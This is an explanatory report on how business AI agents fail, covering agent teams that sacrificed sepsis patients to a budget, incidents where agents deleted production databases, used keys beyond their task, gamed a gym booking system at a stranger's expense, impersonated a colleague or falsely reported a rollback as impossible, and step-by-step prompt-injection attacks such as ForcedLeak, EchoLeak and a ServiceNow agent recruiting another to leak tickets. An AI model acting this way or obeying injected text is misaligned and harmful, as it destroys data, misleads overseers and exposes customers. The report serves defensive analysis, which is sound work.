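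These reviewers look at proposed actions as they come up, so they can miss harm that is visible only across several actions in a job.

### When a team of agents shares the work

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. Each team had a project manager and eight coders. The manager split the job into eight parts and handed them out to the coders, who could not message one another. The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

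In the first task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The experiment measures which goal the agents sacrificed.

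Teams sacrificed the patients more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the second task, building a news recommender that draws many views without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. So a buyer can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or from how a team did on another task.

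The researchers attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else, as people often do. A single agent usually tested the finished sepsis program on real data, saw that it was sending dying patients home, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams tested less often, and when they did find the problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's responsibility. Across the five models, single agents caught the problem about 24 percentage points more often than teams. That gap shrank to 4 points after the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and attempted a fix. For the recommender, the explanation fitted less well and held consistently for only one model.

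A Claude model labelled these behaviours from the transcripts after the researchers had told it how each run turned out, which may have biased its labels. It had to support each label with a quotation, which limits any bias but may not eliminate it.

The remedies that managers might try first mostly failed. On the sepsis task, the results were:

| Change to the team | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
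| Another agent reviews each part before the coder can finish | Didn't close it |
| The same review, with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system | Didn't close it |
| Every coder is told they are personally responsible for safety | Didn't close it |
| Coders must report safety concerns to the manager | Didn't close it |
| A group chat for the whole team | Partly closed it with two models |
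| The manager writes a safety document before dividing the work | Small and inconsistent improvement |
| One coder becomes safety lead, with power to change any file | Closed it with three models, uneven with two |
| Safety document and safety lead together | Reliably closed it |

The combination also worked best on the recommender, although Opus 4.6 teams stayed 8 points behind. It was again the most effective remedy in a third set of tasks, where agents wrote consulting proposals for clients ranging from a hospital to a company trying to evade sanctions. On these tasks, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 and smaller or inconsistent for newer models.

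A reviewer needs little context to recognise a command that deletes a database, but one who sees only an eighth of a sepsis program can approve it in good faith. The safety lead looked at the whole program and had the authority to change it. For a procurement team, the equivalent would be an agent that follows a sample of invoices from arrival to payment and can stop them.

Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models. They treated the single agent's choice as the right one, though a hospital manager with a fixed budget might disagree. The teams had no attackers or members with conflicting goals.

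### When each agent has its own user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four kinds of scarce shared resource: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue of software changes, and group orders or bookings. Teams did worse in all four settings. With the computing budget, a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team achieved 30%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

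In the group orders, agents often overrode each other's changes, and in over half of the runs with Claude teams, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person. Another common failure was placing the order before reading a message with someone's request. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages made 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference, although having a lead agent helped a great deal with the computing budget. In the clinic, better instructions were enough for teams to overtake the single agent. Teams can therefore close the gap with single agents, but the fix apparently differs by task.

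### Which agent approved the payment?

Suppose the company replaces its procurement agent with three. One finds the supplier's details, one plans the day's payments and one sends them. The first takes a bank account number from an old email, but the supplier closed that account last year. The second lists the account as confirmed, the third sends the money there, and a clerk approves the batch from a summary.

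The Five Eyes guidance describes a very similar case and explains why it would be hard to investigate. Each agent saw only its own part of the job, and the logs are stored in different places. Operators may not see every sub-agent that took part. Running the same request again may not reproduce the error, because a model can respond differently to an identical prompt. The log will clearly show the clerk's approval, so the clerk may well get the blame despite having had the least information.

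The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own identity and keys, keeping one log of all messages between agents, recording who delegated which permission to whom, and preventing agents from writing to the logs. They also want company policy to define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. These measures would help the investigator find where the old account number came from. They would help less with the sepsis teams, where the main failure was a test that nobody ran. Logs record what each agent did, and a missed task can be attributed to someone only if the company had already assigned it.

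The chain can also extend outside the company. If the supplier uses an agent to send its invoices and answer questions about them, half of the conversation that led to the payment is in the supplier's logs.

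## What goes wrong when no one is attacking?

Agents have also damaged real business systems without an attacker. The best-documented case is at PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments, customers and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database while working on an unrelated task.

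### The PocketOS deletion

Most of the details come from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He published his account a little over 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone had recovered the data. The events went as follows:

1. The task. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes shouldn't reach customers.
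2. The obstacle. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details didn't work.
3. The guess. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway. It seems to have assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.
4. The credential. The agent needed a key to delete the volume, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.
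5. The missing confirmation. The agent sent a single command. Railway's system accepted the key and deleted the volume immediately, without asking anyone to confirm.
6. The backups. The volume held the live data. Railway stored the ordinary backups in the same volume, so they disappeared as well.

The deletion took nine seconds by Crane's count, and the newest copy of the data he could find was three months old. When people arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms, his customers, rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

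Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and it used them to restore the database on the Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the restoration took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in contact. The recovery was apparently complete, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Most of the disruption therefore came from the delay in finding out that the data could be recovered.

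### Who was responsible?

Crane described the incident as a failure of Cursor, of Railway and of the backup design, and left the model's responsibility for a later post. He put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* noted. The incident was also a failure of his own company.

| Party | Part in the deletion |
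|---|---|
| The model (Claude Opus 4.6) | Chose deletion as the fix for a login problem, used a key meant for something else, and didn't check what the volume contained |
| The coding tool (Cursor) | Advertised guardrails against destructive commands, which didn't stop this one |
| The hosting company (Railway) | Deleted data immediately on a single command, and kept ordinary backups with the data they were supposed to protect |
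| The customer (PocketOS) | Left a key with full access where the agent could read it, and had no recent copy of its own elsewhere |

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said that customers could already limit a key to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS had used the broadest kind. He conceded that Railway's set-up process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. A key limited to staging would have protected the live data. But Crane also wanted keys limited by type of action, so that a key for web domains couldn't delete storage. Railway's reply describes permissions that specific only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

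Railway already gave people who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to change their mind, but it did not apply this delay when a program sent the same command directly. It has since added the delay for programs.

Crane also anticipated the objection that he should have used a better model. He was paying for Anthropic's flagship and had given it explicit safety rules. His case is good evidence that buying the best model isn't enough. It doesn't show that better models make no difference, because nobody knows how many similar mistakes a cheaper model would have made on the same work.

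### Replit, Kiro and the gym

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software, deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) includes the deletion among nine incidents it reviewed. The user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, reported that the agent then told him a rollback couldn't restore the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked. He also complained of invented data and false test results.

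The second case is in dispute. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that shows customers their cloud spending went down. *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, published by The Decoder, summarises a Financial Times report on the outage. According to that report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and the agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment. The interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter and reported that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval.

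Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a role with the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the outage affected one service in one region and that it received no customer inquiries about it. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened in another part of Amazon.

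The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its reply, Amazon blames the permissions that made the deletion possible, but doesn't deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Blaming the permissions is reasonable, but an ordinary script, unlike Kiro, deletes an environment only if somebody has written that command into it. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in how the outage is explained, while the Financial Times relied on anonymous sources. After the outage, Amazon made review by a second engineer mandatory for access to production systems.

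On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported the third case, in which a man it called Andrew had asked his assistant to book his gym classes. According to Willison (2026), the assistant ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, the model also used at PocketOS. It got around the gym's limits and booked classes months ahead. ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news site, reports that Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list.

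The agent found that the booking system let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation, and tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list. That person lost their place, and Andrew moved from fourth to third. He asked the agent to undo the cancellation. According to Cyber Daily, it replied, "I can't add them back," and explained that the other customer would have to rejoin at the back of the list.

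The gym agent did much less damage than the other two, but it harmed a stranger who had no say in how Andrew used it. A procurement agent could harm a supplier in the same way.

### How the mistakes happened

Some of these failures begin when the agent misreads what the user wants. Andrew asked whether the agent could move him up, and may have wanted only an answer. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off-limits, so an agent has to work out the limits from context. In its opening example, three of four coding agents given the same request to tidy up destroyed an old settings file. The paper treats this as a problem of authorization rather than ability, because an agent can finish its task and still do damage in the process.

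An agent can also lose an instruction it was given. After an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, she said it had dropped her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised a long conversation. Her explanation is plausible. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, explains that software which shortens an agent's history keeps whatever seems relevant to the task. A prohibition may not seem relevant until the agent breaks it, so the software may drop it.

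At PocketOS, the main fault was an unchecked assumption. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar experience that the engineer Alexey Grigorev had with Claude Code. A set-up mistake on his new laptop made the automation misidentify which systems were real, and the agent erased the live website instead of some duplicates. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, and blamed himself for letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested coding agents and found that they tended to act before reading the files their work depended on. Some removed the wrong file because they hadn't checked which other files used it.

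Shortcuts are harder to prevent because they often look like progress. Deleting and rebuilding an environment, for example, does clear whatever was wrong with it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) classed the gym case as specification gaming, in which an agent meets the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

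The last problem is misreporting. In the Replit incident, Lemkin could have lost his data if he had believed the false statement about the rollback. A false report doesn't always come from the model. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of them, a provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent. The software around the agents then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In a finance department, such an answer might say that a batch was complete when it wasn't.

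The gym agent, by contrast, accurately reported what it had done and what it couldn't undo. That honesty is valuable, but the report came too late to help the person on the waiting list.

### What a confession is worth

Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain its actions. The reply included the line "I violated every principle I was given" and listed failures such as guessing instead of checking. News coverage emphasized the reply, and Crane presented it as an on-the-record admission of guilt.

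The agent's contrite explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that AI systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that they tend to produce what will please the user. After the deletion, that conversation included the command, its result and a question from an angry customer. The agent was therefore likely to respond with contrition whatever had led it to issue the command.

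The confession also seems to overstate what the agent did wrong. It quotes an instruction that forbids destructive commands in git, the software programmers use to track versions of their code, but deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. The confession presents the deletion as a plain violation of the rule, when the agent arguably broke only its spirit.

Parts of the confession can still help an investigator. The agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether staging and production shared the volume, and an investigator could verify that from the log of its actions. The log wouldn't be enough to establish whether the agent had "guessed", though, because that is a claim about why it sent the command.

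### How small errors add up

The longer a job is, the more chances an agent has to make one of these mistakes. Suppose each step succeeds with probability r, every step has to succeed, errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A job of n steps then succeeds with probability rⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
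| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, it finishes 61% of these jobs. If it repairs nine out of ten, it finishes 90%.

Real agents don't follow the formula closely, and studies differ on whether they do better or worse than it predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests to business software. The models passed 93% of individual subtasks and 74% of chains of 20, excluding the 8% of chain attempts on tasks that no model ever passed. With those attempts included, they passed 61% of the chains. Pass rates on the long chains were 33 percentage points higher than independent errors would predict.

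Some of that gap may come from the design of the test. An agent could often reach the goal without completing all the earlier subtasks, and half of the successful 20-subtask runs took 14 calls or fewer. The failures were also less serious than they sound, because in 77% of the failed runs the agent put the records into the correct final state and only got its answer wrong. The graders failed answers for leaving out a reference number or putting a figure inside a sentence, problems a clerk could usually fix.

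*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that reliability falls faster on long tasks than it would if errors were independent. It covers 23,392 runs of ten models, some of them already old. One model succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Independent errors would predict about 33% on tasks four times as long, but it managed only 22.2%. The averages across all ten models don't fit the paper's conclusion very well. Success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, while a crude version of the same calculation would predict about 34%. Most likely, some models get much worse on long tasks and others cope fairly well.

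Researchers agree more about what happens after the first mistake. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from an error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that long runs fail because agents seldom notice or reverse an early mistake, rather than because they make mistakes more often.

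Wang and colleagues studied how this happens in 95 failed runs. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A Claude model did the labelling. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents catch their own mistakes and go on to succeed. The results do suggest that agents already had the information they needed to avoid many of the failures. For example, the procurement agent might send the remittance to the supplier's old address even though it has an email with the new one.

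### Tests on business tasks with rules

Newer tests try to measure how often agents complete ordinary office work while following company rules. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (October 2026) covers software for managing customer records. It ran 16 systems on 555 tasks and counted a task as a success only if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden. Scores ranged from 64% to 84%.

The systems succeeded in 66.8% of attempts on tasks with explicit policy limits, compared with 82.1% on tasks that had no prohibitions to check. They stayed within the prohibitions in 91.2% of attempts on the tasks with limits, so roughly three quarters of the failures there came from getting some other part of the job wrong. The tasks with limits may also just be harder.

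*BizAgentBench* (2026), also from October, uses longer jobs and separates three requirements: reaching the goal, following the required process, and leaving protected things alone. Claude Opus 5 met all three in 64.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. Opus 5 broke a process or protection rule in only 2 of its 50 runs. In its other 16 failed runs, it followed the rules but didn't reach the goal. Weaker models broke the rules far more often, and the worst did so in 83% of runs. Every model was more likely to skip a required step than to damage something protected.

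An agent that succeeds at a job once doesn't always succeed at it again. GPT-6 Sol's score fell to 40.0% when *BizAgentBench* required success in all three attempts at a task. A company that tries an agent only once on each of its typical jobs could easily overestimate it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as separate from ability and warns that improving one doesn't automatically improve the other. Results from Wan and colleagues fit that view, with 19 models scoring within seven percentage points of each other when one success in five attempts was enough, but 44 points apart when all five had to succeed.

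Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, tested 19 models in a simulated company with its own versions of products such as Salesforce and Slack. The models faced harmful requests and misleading records, and 40% of the runs that produced an answer contained a violation. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke violations, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often they occur in ordinary work.

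The most common violations were false claims about actions or records, which occurred in 290 of 2,304 runs. Agents disclosed sensitive data to the wrong audience in 249 runs. In one task, a misleading Slack message led 16 of the 19 models to report the wrong status for a support ticket. Companies have many outdated chat messages, so this could happen without anybody trying to mislead the agent.

The study also shows that a low violation rate isn't enough, because an agent can break few rules by doing very little. The four models with the fewest violations broke rules in 22% to 24% of runs, but one of them, Nova Pro, did the task correctly in only 30 runs.

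Scores like these go out of date quickly. In June 2026, *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues) reported a best score of 0.663 out of 1, achieved with GPT-5.5, on tasks from real workplace sessions. The October tests use newer models and different scoring, so the difference in scores doesn't measure how much agents improved over the summer. Even the best October results are far worse than the one harmful action in 10,000 assumed for the procurement agent, although most failed test runs would have cost a company far less than $50,000.

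### What incident reports cannot show

The case reports are most useful for showing how failures happen. They are much less useful for estimating how often, because they leave out the uneventful work. If agents around the world took a billion actions a day and one in 100 million destroyed something important, there would be ten disasters a day, even though each agent was extremely reliable. If they took only a million actions a day, ten disasters would mean that agents were far too dangerous to use.

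Reports are also biased towards failures that people notice. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known. Someone will notice a deleted database within minutes, but a wrong bank account in a supplier's file might go unnoticed until the supplier complains. Cases with a dramatic detail spread most widely, such as the one Fadilpašić (2026) covered in *'I broke something'*, in which an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

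Incident databases inherit these problems and can add new ones. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. In Crane's account, the agent understood the task well enough but went beyond it when it met an obstacle. A researcher who used such summaries to count the causes of incidents could misclassify this one.

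It is also unclear whether people would do better. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer tried to resolve a conflict between two volumes by deleting one, and chose the one with the production data. The customer used the same command as Crane's agent, and their post, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), doesn't mention using an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. In 2017, a typing mistake took down part of Amazon's cloud and many of the websites that depended on it (King, 2017, *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*).

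The closest these sources come to comparing AI with people is on code quality. Nolan cites a CodeRabbit analysis of 470 proposed code changes, which found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written changes as in human-written ones. CodeRabbit sells code review, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, and a flaw in a proposed change is much less serious than a deleted database.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It could settle much of the argument about Kiro by publishing how many changes its engineers and its agents each make to production systems, and how many from each group cause an outage.

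## How can an outsider turn a company's agent against it?

The PocketOS agent did its damage without an attacker. But a fraudster could easily reach the procurement agent, because the invoices inbox accepts mail from anyone. One email could be enough to misuse the agent through prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in material it reads.

### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

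A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text it has received. The company's instructions, the supplier's email and the agent's saved notes all arrive as one sequence of tokens. A developer can label the email as untrusted, which makes the model less likely to follow instructions in it, but the label is just more text in the same sequence and can't guarantee that the model will ignore them.

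In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this weakness with an older one, SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly built website pastes whatever a visitor types in a form straight into a database command, so a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare because programmers found a proper fix, called parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database puts the text in the blank and never runs it as a command.

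Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark which text is data, or screen incoming text for attacks. Each makes an injection less likely to work, but none reliably stops an attacker who keeps trying. For example, a filter for known phrases fails once the attacker rewords the message.

In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), US government testers wrote new attacks for a 2024 model that had resisted the known ones fairly well. The share of attempts that made the agent do what the attacker wanted rose from 11% to 81%. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) report that attacks on five newer models succeeded between 10.7% and 29.6% of the time.

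David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its permissions, by making it check whose request it is carrying out before it uses them. A language model has to infer whose request it is from text that the attacker partly wrote. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that prompt injection isn't a problem one solves and moves on from. Some newer designs use software around the model to keep instructions separate from untrusted data, but the model itself can still be confused.

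The academic literature mostly agrees that the cause is misplaced trust. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to it. Chu classified the papers alone, so another reader might have sorted some differently.

### ForcedLeak, step by step

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that work with those records. On 28 July 2025 the security company Noma reported a way to steal the records through an agent. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw, which Noma named ForcedLeak, affected any organisation that used Agentforce together with Web-to-Lead, a feature for public enquiry forms. It scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity. The attack would go like this:

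1. The public form. A company puts a form on its website for people interested in its products. Web-to-Lead turns each submission into a lead, the record of a possible customer. Anyone can fill in the form.
2. The hidden instruction. The attacker writes an instruction for an AI agent into one of the fields. Salesforce stores it with the rest of the customer data, and nothing happens yet.
3. The ordinary request. Later, an employee asks the agent to go through the new leads.
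4. The access. The agent reads the planted text as part of its job and looks up other customers' records. It has permission to do this, because staff need it for normal sales work.
5. The way out. Salesforce already stopped agents from sending data to arbitrary websites. However, as Dataconomy (2025) explains, its list of approved domains included one whose registration had expired, so an attacker could buy it and collect whatever arrived there.

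In the last step, the attacker could extract the data through the web address of an image. Loading the image sends the full address, including the stolen data, to whoever owns the domain. Willison, a programmer who has followed prompt injection for years, called this a classic example of this type of bug.

The employee did nothing careless. Staff training would hardly have helped, because the request was normal and the malicious text was in a record the employee might never have opened.

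Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* also advised customers to search their existing leads for unusual instructions, since a planted lead can stay in the database until an agent reads it. Salesforce described the fix as preventing agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, but did not claim that agents would ignore instructions in leads.

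### EchoLeak, ShareLeak and PipeLeak

Three similar flaws in Microsoft and Salesforce products became public between June 2025 and April 2026. The table sets them beside ForcedLeak.

| Flaw | Product | Attacker's way in | Data's way out | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (2025) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | A web address containing the data | Patched it and listed it as a security flaw |
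| ForcedLeak (2025) | Salesforce Agentforce | A public sales form | An approved domain that had expired | Patched it |
| ShareLeak (2026) | Microsoft Copilot Studio | A SharePoint form | An Outlook email | Patched it and listed it as a security flaw |
| PipeLeak (2026) | Salesforce Agentforce | A public sales form | An email from the agent | Called the way out "configuration-specific" |

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In an attack called EchoLeak, one email from a stranger could steal some of that material without the employee clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past several defences in a row, including Microsoft's filter for injection attempts and its removal of suspicious links. Researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the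 patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported that the default settings had left users exposed, but that Microsoft said attackers hadn't taken any customer data.

Capsule Security found the two later flaws. One of them, ShareLeak, affected Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. An attacker typed text into the comments field of a form, and the software added it to the agent's instructions without screening it. The agent then looked up customer data and emailed it to the attacker.

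In Capsule's test, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent still emailed the data out. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that the software meant to catch leaks wasn't triggered, because the agent had sent the email through Outlook in the approved way. A detector that raises an alarm without stopping the action does not increase d, the share of harmful actions that checks stop.

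PipeLeak used the same kind of public sales form as ForcedLeak. Capsule says it worked despite Salesforce's earlier fix because that fix covered web addresses, but the agent could also send email. In its test, Capsule found no limit on how many customer records the agent would hand over, and the employee who had set the agent to work saw no sign of the theft.

Vendors often block a particular attack but leave their agents open to others. Earlier in 2025, Zenity Labs got a Copilot Studio agent to email customer data to an attacker. Microsoft fixed the problem within two months, but Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* concluded from further tests that the fix mainly recognised the malicious text Zenity had used. That November, Capsule found ShareLeak in the same product.

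Microsoft 365 Copilot has had similar flaws. In June 2026 TechRadar reported SearchLeak, a flaw that could expose a victim's inbox and files after a single click. Two months later Microsoft patched another flaw that let attackers steal data through a crafted link, according to *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

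### Was the product at fault, or the settings?

Microsoft listed ShareLeak in the public catalogue of security flaws and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. The patch was in place on 15 January 2026, three months before Capsule published its findings.

According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), Salesforce acknowledged the PipeLeak injection but said the theft depended on how a customer had set up the agent, because customers could require a person to approve such actions. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that "if the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent."

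Paz overstates the problem, because an agent that sorts leads all day and asks for approval only before it emails someone outside the company would still save a lot of work. But Salesforce's answer is also weaker than it sounds. Approval protects a company only if the reviewer notices something wrong, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, fewer than one in seven blocked a clearly dangerous command. The safeguard is also optional, so it doesn't protect companies that never switch it on.

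Both flaws have been fixed, according to CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data*. Claw Times, a less established source, says Salesforce later told VentureBeat that it had fixed the scenario and that its agents ask a person to confirm emails by default. It matters to the dispute whether that was already the default when Capsule ran its test, because if it was, Capsule tested an agent with a protection switched off.

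An agent's settings can make a large difference to its security. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested email agents on phishing, meaning messages designed to trick people into opening a malicious link. One model, GPT-4o-mini, let through under 1% of the phishing emails when its standing instructions put security first, and 97% when they stressed efficiency. That model is old, and the test used ordinary phishing rather than prompt injection. Still, a customer who writes "work quickly and don't bother people" into an agent's instructions may be weakening its security without knowing it.

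A vendor that accepts that its product has a flaw can repair every customer's agent at once, but if it blames the settings, each customer has to learn about the problem and change them. The model in both products cannot separate instructions from data, and no customer can fix that. Vendors also choose the default settings, so it is probably fairest for them to ship agents with risky actions restricted and for customers to be responsible for what happens if they remove those restrictions.

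### The ServiceNow agent that recruited another

Many companies use ServiceNow's software to handle IT support requests. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and pass on work they can't do themselves. In AppOmni's report, security researcher Aaron Costello describes how a user with very few permissions could exploit this.

In Costello's test, the low-level user could create support tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. Costello used that account to create a ticket with a hidden instruction in its description. An administrator then asked a harmless-looking agent, whose job was to read and categorise tickets, to process it. That agent couldn't carry out the instruction itself, so the system passed the work to a more powerful agent that could edit records. The second agent copied the text of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, where he could read it from the low-level account.

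The attack worked because Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the person who starts them, in this case an administrator, regardless of who wrote the text they read. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and to email company records to an outside address. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was turned on throughout.

A company that checked each agent separately could easily miss this, because the first agent could only read and summarise tickets, which looks like least privilege. But agents published to the same channel joined the same team by default, where other agents could find them, so a stranger who could influence one agent could indirectly use the others' tools.

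ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation. He broadly agreed that the cause was configuration. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the problem wasn't a bug in the AI, but pointed out that the risky options were the defaults. He recommended that companies put powerful agents in separate teams and have a person supervise any tool that edits records or sends email.

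### What an attacker needs to steal data

The Microsoft and Salesforce attacks all depended on agents that combined three things: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In a 2025 post on EchoLeak, he noted that the same type of theft had already appeared in a dozen products.

The combination is common because all three are useful. A sales agent, for example, needs to see customer records, read enquiries and send messages. Willison argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three, usually the ability to send information out, because an attacker will find even a 1% gap.

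The route by which stolen data gets out can be hard to identify, though. Salesforce blocked untrusted web addresses after ForcedLeak, but PipeLeak sent data out by email. At ServiceNow, the stolen text never had to leave the company's software, because the attacker already had an account and could read it in a ticket. An attacker inside the company may be able to collect stolen data from any shared record that the agent can edit.

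### Payments and records need no way out

An attacker who wants the agent to change something doesn't need it to send any information back. If the procurement agent pays an $18,400 invoice into the wrong account, the finance system sends the money, and the fraudster never has to see any company records. The attack needs only text from an outsider and an agent with permission to make the change. Blocking the agent's email and web access would not stop it.

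Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) demonstrates this with a travel-booking agent that the security company built for the test. A simple prompt injection made the agent change the price of a trip to $0. The agent also revealed customers' card details, though these were dummy data, according to Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*. An agent that only answered questions about prices would not have needed permission to edit them.

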